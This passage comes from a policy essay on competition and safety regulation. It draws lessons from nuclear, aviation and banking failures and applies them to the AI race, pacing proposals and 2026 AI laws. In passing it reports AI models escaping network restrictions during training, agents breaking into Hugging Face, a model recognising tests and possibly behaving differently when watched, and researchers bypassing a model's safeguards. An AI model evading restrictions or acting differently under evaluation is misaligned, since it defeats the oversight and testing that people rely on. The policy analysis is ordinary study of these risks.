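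The reactor partly melted in October 1966 after a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant, but it released no unusual radiation outside the plant. The accident is not clear proof that the panel was right, because engineers had added the plate late in construction as a safety measure.

Electricity companies were less eager than the government. Nuclear plants cost more than coal plants, and private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage for each reactor. General Electric said it would stop work on a plant it was building unless the government provided more insurance, so in 1957 Congress promised to cover a further $500 million of damage. The law protected victims, but it also removed a commercial reason for companies to go slowly.

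The clearest evidence that promotion affected how the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) handled safety is its response to tests of emergency cooling in late 1970 and early 1971. Researchers in Idaho heated a model reactor core 9 inches long, let its cooling water escape through a break, and injected emergency water. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. A real core was 144 inches long and had a different design, so the result did not prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the tests secret, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. At the time, the AEC was under pressure to license plants faster and was asking President Nixon to support fast breeder reactors, to which it had already moved money from safety research on ordinary reactors.

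None of this led to a known public disaster. Walker and Wellock, who were historians at the agency that took over the AEC's safety work, say it mainly harmed public trust. They also credit the AEC's staff with imposing strict requirements that the industry opposed.

Congress split the AEC with a law that President Ford signed in October 1974, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The NRC had a clear duty to put safety first, but its independence did not help it foresee what would go wrong at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where about half of a reactor's core melted in March 1979. A valve had stuck open, the control panel confused the operators, and they cut the emergency cooling to a trickle although it had started as designed. The AEC had approved the plant's construction, and the NRC had licensed it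 to run.

Congress split the AEC before any commercial reactor had seriously harmed the public, which gives some hope that governments could reform AI oversight before a disaster. But the split came long after 1956, when congressional staff considered a separate safety agency and advised against it, mainly because they expected it to struggle to recruit qualified people. A new AI regulator would have the same trouble, since developers can pay experts far more.

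The AEC's practice of approving construction before settling safety questions is also a poor fit for AI. A half-built reactor contains no fuel, but one of OpenAI's models got past network restrictions while still in training.

### Japan's regulator and the Fukushima accident

Japan kept promotion and safety regulation together for much longer. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off outside electricity to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami then flooded its backup generators. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

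*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) called the accident "manmade". It found that the regulator, NISA, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA told electricity companies that they didn't need to plan for a total loss of power, then asked them to write the justification. It also let TEPCO postpone earthquake reinforcements, and TEPCO had made none on the three reactors that melted down. TEPCO resisted new rules because they might interrupt its operations or weaken its position in lawsuits.

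This is strong evidence that NISA supervised TEPCO poorly, but it is harder to show that better supervision would have prevented the accident. In 2008, TEPCO received an estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres above sea level at the plant, whose main buildings stood at 10 metres. TEPCO asked for more research instead of building protection. The Supreme Court of Japan, in *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022), ruled that the government was not liable for failing to order that protection. In the estimate, water entered from the south-east and was up to 2.6 metres deep around the main buildings. The real tsunami also came from the east and was up to 5.5 metres deep there, so a seawall designed for the estimate would probably not have kept it out.

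One judge dissented. Before the ruling, 12 of 23 lower-court decisions had found both the government and TEPCO negligent, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The majority considered only a seawall, the measure that the government would most likely have ordered. The National Diet of Japan's inquiry also considered precautions that the United States had ordered after the September 11 attacks. NISA never passed these on to TEPCO, and the inquiry thought they might have prevented the accident.

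The inquiry's chairman also blamed a national habit of obedience and a reluctance to question authority. If he was right, moving the regulator out of the ministry would not have been enough.

Japan set up a separate Nuclear Regulation Authority with stricter rules in 2012. The country had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident, and only 15 have restarted, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The new authority has been willing to make the industry wait, but it still depends on the companies' data, as a scandal at the Hamaoka plant showed.

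The Hamaoka nuclear plant lies in an area where a very large earthquake is likely. Its owner, Chubu Electric, told the authority that it had simulated 20 sets of earthquake waves and selected the one closest to the average. But employees had first picked the wave they wanted, then chosen 19 others that made it look average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that a committee of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. Employees had felt pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart, and managers dismissed whistleblowers' warnings in 2019 and 2021.

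The authority had broadly approved Chubu's earthquake figure in September 2023 (The Japan News, *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data*, 2026). It started to investigate only in February 2025, after a whistleblower's tip. But once it had confirmed the fraud, it scrapped the review even though the government wanted more reactors running (Associated Press, *Japan’s nuclear watchdog halts plant’s reactor safety screening over falsified data*, 2026), a step NISA might not have taken.

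An AI developer could cheat in a similar way by running a safety test under 20 different conditions and reporting only the most favourable result. Outside testers could catch this by repeating the test, but an AI model, unlike an earthquake fault, might behave differently when someone is measuring it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 1996, Congress removed the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) duty to promote aviation. But the FAA still let manufacturers' employees check much of a new aircraft's design on its behalf, because it lacked the staff and technical knowledge to check everything itself. Boeing's employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX while the company hurried to compete with Airbus's fuel-efficient A320neo.

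The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. At first MCAS acted only in steep turns at high speed, but Boeing changed this during development, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act fact sheet* (2020). The final version could act repeatedly on readings from a single sensor, and the pilots' manuals didn't explain it. When the sensor gave false readings, MCAS pushed two planes into dives their pilots couldn't stop. The crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people.

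Investigators have firmly established that MCAS contributed to both crashes. The evidence for competition's role is less direct but still good. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, so it had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the main factors the committee identified, including production pressure, concealment, and the divided loyalties of employees who represented the FAA while working for Boeing.

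Delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes well. The FAA had used it for decades, and between early 2009 and early 2018 no passenger died in an accident on a scheduled US airline. The FAA also made one of the worst decisions itself. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing prepared new software. The second crash came about three months after that estimate.

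In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, and the original fault has not caused another crash. But the reforms seem to have done less to fix the company than the software. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the plane without four bolts. Investigators blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and again criticised the FAA's oversight.

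AI regulators will probably have to delegate too, because a developer knows its own model better than any outsider. But they may not be able to withdraw an unsafe model the way aviation authorities grounded every MAX within days of the second crash. China grounded its MAX jets two days before the United States did, so a foreign regulator could protect its own passengers when the FAA was slow. No authority can recall every copy of an AI model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers needed to run it.

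### London and New York before the 2008 crisis

London and New York competed for banks' business, which put pressure on their regulators. British law required the Financial Services Authority (FSA) to consider the country's competitive position. A 2007 report for New York's mayor and one of the state's senators warned that strict American rules were driving business to London.

That year, Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) led the purchase of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. RBS had too little capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses, and the British government had to rescue it in 2008. The FSA examined its own part in this in *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011). The Independent quotes a passage saying that if the FSA's leaders had proposed stricter supervision before the crisis, they would almost certainly have faced complaints that they were harming London's competitiveness.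 The FSA had an obvious reason to share the blame with politicians, but ministers had indeed called for a "light touch".

Competition between the two cities explains only part of the crisis. International standards let banks across the world hold too little capital, as Out-Law News notes, so a tougher British supervisor would still have enforced weak rules. *Turner report published*, which summarises a 2009 review by the FSA's chairman, also lists imbalances in the world economy and financial innovation of little social value among the underlying causes. Banks had already made many of the bad mortgages by the time New York's leaders received their report, so the report can't have caused those loans.

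After the crisis, new international standards called Basel III made banks hold more capital. Under those standards, RBS could not have bid for ABN AMRO or paid any dividends from 2005 onwards, according to Finextra's *FSA publishes report into failure of RBS*. Britain abolished the FSA in 2013 and made the Bank of England responsible for keeping banks sound. British banks got through the pandemic without another rescue. But in 2023 Parliament gave the new regulators a secondary duty to support competitiveness and growth, so part of the old conflict has returned.

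Of the four cases, this one is the most like an AI race between countries, because regulators feared losing business to other countries and the harm crossed borders. Common minimum standards reduced that fear. However, governments could repair much of the damage with money, which they could not do after a permanent loss of control over AI. Britain, for example, put £45.5 billion into RBS and had recovered all but about £10 billion by the time it sold its last shares in 2025.

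### When strict rules spread

Competition for a market can also make rules stricter. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. California set tougher limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them to avoid losing such a large market. Once they had paid for cleaner designs, they had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere. In the 1980s, German carmakers that already met American standards supported stricter European ones, which some of their French and Italian rivals would find harder to meet.

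The European Union and California have both passed AI laws that could spread in this way, since few developers would want to give up either market. But selling different software in different places is easier than building two kinds of car. In 2024, Meta kept some of its AI models out of the EU because of uncertainty about European rules.

Rules about products also spread more easily than rules about how companies make them, because officials can turn away a polluting car but can't easily inspect a foreign factory. Some of the greatest dangers from AI may arise during training or when a developer uses a model internally, before there is a product to turn away. California could make its own air cleaner even if Texas did nothing, but it couldn't protect its residents from an AI that escaped from a developer in Texas.

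Carmakers also began to compete on safety once buyers could compare it. In 1997, a European organisation called Euro NCAP started publishing crash-test ratings. Carmakers complained that no car could earn four stars for protecting its occupants, but a Volvo did within months. The Rover 100 got one star, and its production ended that year.

Protection for pedestrians improved much more slowly. It had a separate rating, which buyers could ignore because a better score would mostly help strangers. In 2009, Euro NCAP combined the ratings, so a car could no longer get top marks by protecting only the people inside it. A rating for AI models could likewise combine reliability, which customers already pay for, with the danger to everyone else. It would be much harder to produce than a car rating, because Euro NCAP can crash as many cars as it needs to, while nobody can stage a real loss of control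 to find out which models would cause one.

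## Can racing ahead make the world safer?

Some people who fear advanced AI still want their own country or company to build it first, because they expect someone to build it regardless. A careful developer can stop to fix problems if it has a long lead, but may not dare to if a rival is close behind. In the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model too, a longer lead lets a developer take more precautions.

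Supporters of racing also argue that if only one side holds back, its rival will build the same technology and may handle it worse. A careless rival could lose control of an AI that a careful developer would have kept in check, and an authoritarian government that kept control could use the AI to make its rule permanent. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, who put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

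Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, give a numerical version of this argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They imagine that the United States is about to build a superintelligent AI and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States stops. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction will go ahead, because that halves its chance of the worst outcome.

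The example leaves out any danger that a second superintelligence would add.

### Amodei's plan to stay ahead and slow down

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead and use some of it to work on safety. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he says a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. He proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met its standards, which would include rejecting AI-powered repression.

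At home, he wants outside experts to test the largest models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

By September Amodei thought this was not enough, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

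His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Outside evaluators work inside each frontier developer with access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, including during training. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors.
- Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. They would need an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.
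- Democracies seek agreements with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Amodei considers a global pause unlikely, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He therefore wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", so that they have room to slow down. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, his methods include withholding advanced chips, stopping smugglers, and preventing Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American ones without permission (a form of "distillation").

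In November, Amodei went further and called for a law setting speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still opposed stopping development altogether, and he acknowledged that Anthropic speeds up the whole field when it takes the lead to gain influence.

The plan is consistent, because export controls can slow China without speeding up American developers. But they may make the third step harder. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that *The Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American dominance. *The New Indian Express* also cites a race model in which a laggard sprints while the leader pauses. In that model, the laggard stops when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect.

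### Why winning could be a trap

Katzke and Futerman accept two premises of the case for racing but argue that they are reasons not to race. The first is that superintelligence would give whoever builds it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

If both are true, a rival that sees an American project nearing success has reason to attack it. It might use hackers or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. In one wargame that Katzke and Futerman cite, countries that were behind regularly went to war with the leader.

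Better security wouldn't remove this problem. If rivals can steal the research, they can keep up and the lead disappears. If they can't steal it, they have more reason to attack. They might hold off if they expected to win the race themselves, but then the front-runner wouldn't have the comfortable lead that was supposed to make it careful.

Even if the United States wins the race by a wide margin, it must still control an AI that can defeat any army, including the US military. A decisive advantage also implies very fast progress, since rivals would otherwise have time to catch up or interfere. That speed would leave researchers less time to find control methods that work on the new system.

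Even an AI that obeyed its owners could end American democracy. The few people in charge of it, whether in a company or the government, would have the same advantage over the rest of the country as over foreign armies. A race would also encourage secrecy, leaving the public little chance to decide who controls the AI.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that rivals face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

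The argument is strong against people who want to race because they think superintelligence would be decisive, and who assume the winner will be safe. It is weaker against those who expect only a moderate advantage, or who think a nuclear power would be too afraid of retaliation to attack. The payoffs are also set so that shared restraint is five times as good as being the only one to race, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether that is true.

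### How dangerous does AI have to be?

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but their conclusion is hard to assess without one. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, illustrates this with a country that thinks the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

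To compare the choices, suppose the country values a future it leads at 1, one its rival leads at 0.5, a shared one at 0.75 and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both race, each has an even chance of winning. The lower half of the table divides all the extinction risks by ten.

| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **High danger: race** | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| **High danger: hold back** | 0.20 | 0.68 |
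| **Low danger: race** | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| **Low danger: hold back** | 0.47 | 0.74 |

When the danger is high, the country should race only if its rival does. When it is low, the country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be slightly better off if both held back, which is again a prisoner's dilemma. If restraint always removes four-fifths of the danger, the threshold between these two situations is about a 29% risk of extinction from racing.

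The decision to race also depends on how a government values the possible outcomes. A government that saw no value in a future led by its rival, and valued a shared one at 0.5, would race against a restrained rival even at a 50% risk. People who agree about the danger can therefore still disagree about racing, because some fear permanent dictatorship almost as much as extinction.

Distrust can also keep a race going, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Two governments that both think the danger is high will still race if each expects the other to.

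### When is restraint worth its cost?

Carlsmith supports restraint but says its advocates sometimes ignore its downsides. A delay postpones whatever a safe superintelligence could do, such as curing diseases or preventing other catastrophes. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe that doesn't involve AI. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks each year of delay could easily achieve this for at least the first few years, but perhaps not for decades.

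The lower figure reflects more weight on future generations, who would lose everything in an existential catastrophe but little from a short delay. The result also depends on how fast safety research progresses. For example, if the risk is 50% and waiting doesn't reduce it, there is no reason to wait.

Restraint could also concentrate too much power. A government can regulate competing companies without running any of them, but no neutral authority exists above the United States and China. An international body strong enough to stop both, or one country strong enough to stop everyone else, could abuse that power. And if democracies hold back while an authoritarian state doesn't, they may give up a lead they can't regain.

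Carlsmith expects restraint to work best when it lasts a few years, allows safety research to continue, and sets conditions for resuming development. He is less hopeful about a pause lasting decades, because better methods keep reducing the computing power an AI needs. He cites an estimate that this amount halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. A pause would probably slow the improvement in methods, but AI that does its own research could speed it up.

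A company or country can act alone by "burning a lead", Carlsmith's term for using its lead time to work on safety while staying ahead. This avoids the problem of an overly powerful enforcer, but it gains only as much time as the lead provides.

### Is being first so valuable?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan question how much a lead in AI models matters. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of its effects depends more on how people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence.

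If they are right, a country could build the best model and still be slower to benefit from it. Suppose one country gets a new capability seven months before another, but its army and industry take five years to adopt it while the other's take four. The second country will be using it widely five months before the first. Countries would then gain more by improving their institutions than by shortening safety tests.

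China may already be competing in this way. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of following American models closely and winning through applications such as robots, drones and manufacturing. It infers that China's leaders don't believe in superintelligence, since they would otherwise be more alarmed at being a year or two behind. *The Manhattan Trap* implies that if China isn't racing to superintelligence, the United States has no reason to race either. But an American success might change Chinese leaders' minds, so their lack of alarm may not last.

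The view that organisations must reorganise before AI has large effects fits hospitals and armies better than it fits work inside an AI developer. A model capable of breaking into other companies' computer systems could do so without anyone reorganising first, and a developer can use AI in its own research almost immediately. In those areas, a short lead or a failure could still matter a great deal.

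### How much time would the lead buy?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't learn from American models and methods. Anthropic suggested earlier in 2026 that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing gaps in export controls and stopping distillation. The present lead is shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants, but the lead Anthropic hopes for might be long enough.

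A slowdown needn't shorten the American lead by the same number of months. ChinaTalk points out that if American companies delayed each model's release by another six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to learn from it. But an unreleased model can still do damage, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Limiting computing power or automated research would address more of that danger. ChinaTalk expects such limits to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

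A country can also be far ahead of its rivals while its own companies are close together. OpenAI can't spend six months of the American lead on safety if Anthropic is only weeks behind. Amodei's second step is meant to solve this problem. Without it, a race between American companies could use up the time that export controls had gained.

So far, the companies' delays have lasted weeks. Anthropic's six-week delay equals about a fifth of the American lead over China. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* reports that after OpenAI's pause over Astra, outside testers told the company they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, partly because about half the time it recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI released it anyway. A longer pause would have helped only if the testers had known how to use the time.

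Racing to get a lead can also lose more time than it gains. For example, racing might extend a country's lead from six months to twelve but bring dangerous AI a year closer. If the leader spends a third of its lead on safety, it would get four months of careful work at the end instead of two, but the world would lose twelve months to prepare. Each extra month would have to be worth six of the lost ones for racing to be worthwhile. Late months are probably worth more, because researchers can study more advanced models, but nobody has shown that they are worth six times as much. Export controls avoid this loss if they lengthen the lead only by slowing the rival.

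### Who would check?

A promise to use a lead for safety is worth little if the leader alone decides when it has done enough. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his September plan. That position could lead Amodei to judge his own company too kindly, even if he is sincere.

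Amodei's answer is embedded evaluators, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to have. But the blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the companies have not given these evaluators the same full access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. He adds that Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic can't build AI safely but doesn't explain how he would find out.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. The New Indian Express objects that bank examiners work for the regulator, whereas Anthropic invites its own evaluators and keeps a narrow power to redact what they publish. Sacks says that METR, which Amodei names as a possible evaluator, shares investors and staff with Anthropic. An evaluator appointed and paid by a public authority would be closer to a bank examiner, especially if that authority could stop a training run against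 the company's wishes.

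## Which laws could take away the reward for cutting safety?

An outside evaluator can stop a training run against a company's wishes only if a law gives it that power. A law can also bind the company's competitors, which the company's own promises can't do. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each firm gains 3 by launching early, so both launch early and end up with 1 each. With a fine of more than 3 for an early launch, both firms finish their tests and get 5 each, and neither pays the fine.

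The fine has to apply to both firms. If only firm A faced it, A would finish its tests, B would launch early, and A would end up with −2. A rule that covers only one state or country can put the firms it covers at the same disadvantage.

A minimum standard can also raise safety above the minimum. In the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.4, because the laggard would otherwise overtake it. If a law forbids any level below 0.7, the laggard can then cut safety only to 0.7, so the leader can choose almost 0.9 and still win. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to just over 10%. This assumes that a regulator can measure safety, which nobody can yet do well for AI.

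### Testing and licensing

If the law requires tests before release, a developer can't gain time by skipping them. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed such a law in September 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and require their developers to give the Energy Department code, training data and weights on request. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) adds that a developer who released a model without complying would be fined $1 million a day.

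Laws that require testing depend on tests that work. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that the government can't simply run the tests itself because they don't exist yet. The outside testers of OpenAI's Astra had a similar problem, as they couldn't tell whether it was safe. A rule that covers only release would also miss earlier incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test.

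Licensing goes further, because a developer cannot release a model until an authority approves it. If the tests are inconclusive, the model stays off the market, so the developer has a reason to pay for better tests. But the authority gains power over the developer's revenue. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration could use this power to extract concessions and restrict free speech. A licensing law would therefore need published standards and a right of appeal.

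### Liability

Liability makes a firm pay for harm after it happens, so a firm like the one in the first section could no longer leave others to bear most of the damage. The government also wouldn't have to work out which precautions are best, because the firm would gain by finding them itself.

Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products. People could sue if a developer's failure to take reasonable care caused them harm, including emotional distress. Reason objects that this bill and the testing bill would divert time and money from keeping America's lead in AI.

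Liability works only if a victim can trace the harm to a particular model and the company can afford to pay. It works better when a chatbot harms a teenager than when a model helps an unknown person make a pathogen, and after a permanent loss of control there might be no court to sue in. The standard of reasonable care could also be weak when developers are racing, because a court may accept skipping a test as normal practice if every developer skips it. Courts can find a whole industry careless, but usually only years after the harm.

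### Audits and whistleblowers

A fine deters a firm only if the firm expects the regulator to find out. In the prisoner's dilemma, a regulator that caught one early launch in ten would need a fine of more than 30. If audits and tips from employees raised that rate to one in two, a fine of just over 6 would be enough.

Auditors need access to a company's records and models, and a reason to report what they find. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one. Banning payments that depend on the audit's result doesn't solve this, since an auditor may still want to keep the company as a customer. A regulator could instead assign the auditors and charge the industry for them.

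Employees may know about a shortcut that an auditor would miss. To report it, they need protection against dismissal and someone outside the company who has the power to act. At Japan's Hamaoka plant, warnings to managers achieved nothing until someone tipped off the regulator. But employees and auditors cannot report a fault that nobody has noticed, such as a model behaving well only during tests.

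### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has applied in stages since February 2025. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents, have had to document their models since August 2025. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that developers of the most advanced models must also address the risk of large-scale harm, including from loss of control, hacking and biological weapons.

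The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. For a developer with €20 billion in annual sales, the largest fine would be €600 million, and losing access to the European market could cost much more.

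The Commission made its first formal requests for information on August 29. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some concerned safety, security and outside evaluations, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. But the Commission has limited capacity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began.

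A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27 and delayed a different part of the law, the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring, credit checks, policing, border control and critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The rules were delayed because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities. From December 2, 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

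The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, so it did little to relax the limits on early deployment. It matters more for deference to AI, because it delayed rules that require human oversight of AI in police work and the courts, where officials may otherwise get used to accepting the AI's advice.

### California and New York

California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, written before the law passed, large developers must publish safety policies and risk analyses, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, or they may face fines. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

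Both are mainly transparency laws. They make it harder for a company to publicly claim to be careful while secretly cutting safety. In *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025), Anthropic points out that companies can no longer quietly abandon their commitments.

Companies can still openly abandon their safety promises, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped its promise to pause. Under California's law, a developer largely writes its own standard. A stricter standard creates more ways to violate it, so some companies may promise less. For rivals to be equally careful, the law would have to set minimum requirements for their policies.

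### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

The federal government began 2026 with no comparable rules. After Anthropic revealed Mythos's hacking ability in April, officials planned an executive order on government access to new models before release. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that a May draft gave the government up to 90 days with each model, although developers would take part voluntarily. President Trump postponed the signing planned for May 21, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

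The order he signed on June 2 reduced the period to 30 days. Under the official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers. The order does not mention tests for loss of control or biological weapons. It states that the section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release.

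Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from two of the company's models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had to disable both models for everyone. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

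Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws. It trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on June 30.

The legal basis for the withdrawal was doubtful. Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a prompt to Fable sees only the answer, not the model's weights or code. The government could reply that foreign companies can use those answers to train their own models. A company sued over the order on June 23.

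The withdrawal also gave developers a poor incentive. A penalty encourages care only if careful firms are less likely to receive it. Anthropic says that it, the US government and outside teams had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before the launch. If its account is right, another developer might conclude that being on good terms with Washington matters more than thorough testing.

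On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a wider launch. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law from Congress.

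Just Security, a law and policy journal, predicted that courts would block any mandatory permit system without a legal basis. But if a company agrees to an informal request because it fears something worse, a court may have no order to strike down.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with four steps, which Eastland describes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Companies should set up internal controls for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and unintended model behaviour. They should also have an internal team monitor those controls, hire independent outside auditors, and make a board committee responsible for overseeing both.

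The accord has no legal force and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he said the companies would police each other. The Associated Press notes that the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures or had promised to.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an accord without a fine leaves each firm's gain from launching early at 3. The accord could still help later, because the audits will create records. A board that ignored an auditor's warning would struggle to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care. The accord also states that turning the four steps into law may make sense.

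### Bills before Congress

Congress had not passed these laws by early December. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers have many proposals, from mandatory incident reports to Senator Bernie Sanders's permanent ban on superintelligence, but no consensus on which should pass. The table compares four proposals that would let the government stop a model.

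| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds | Largest reported fine per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act** | Energy Department | No approval after testing | $1 million |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | $10 million |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Homeland Security Department | A serious incident | $20 million |
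| **Anthropic's draft** | A federal judge | Imminent risk of mass harm | Not reported |

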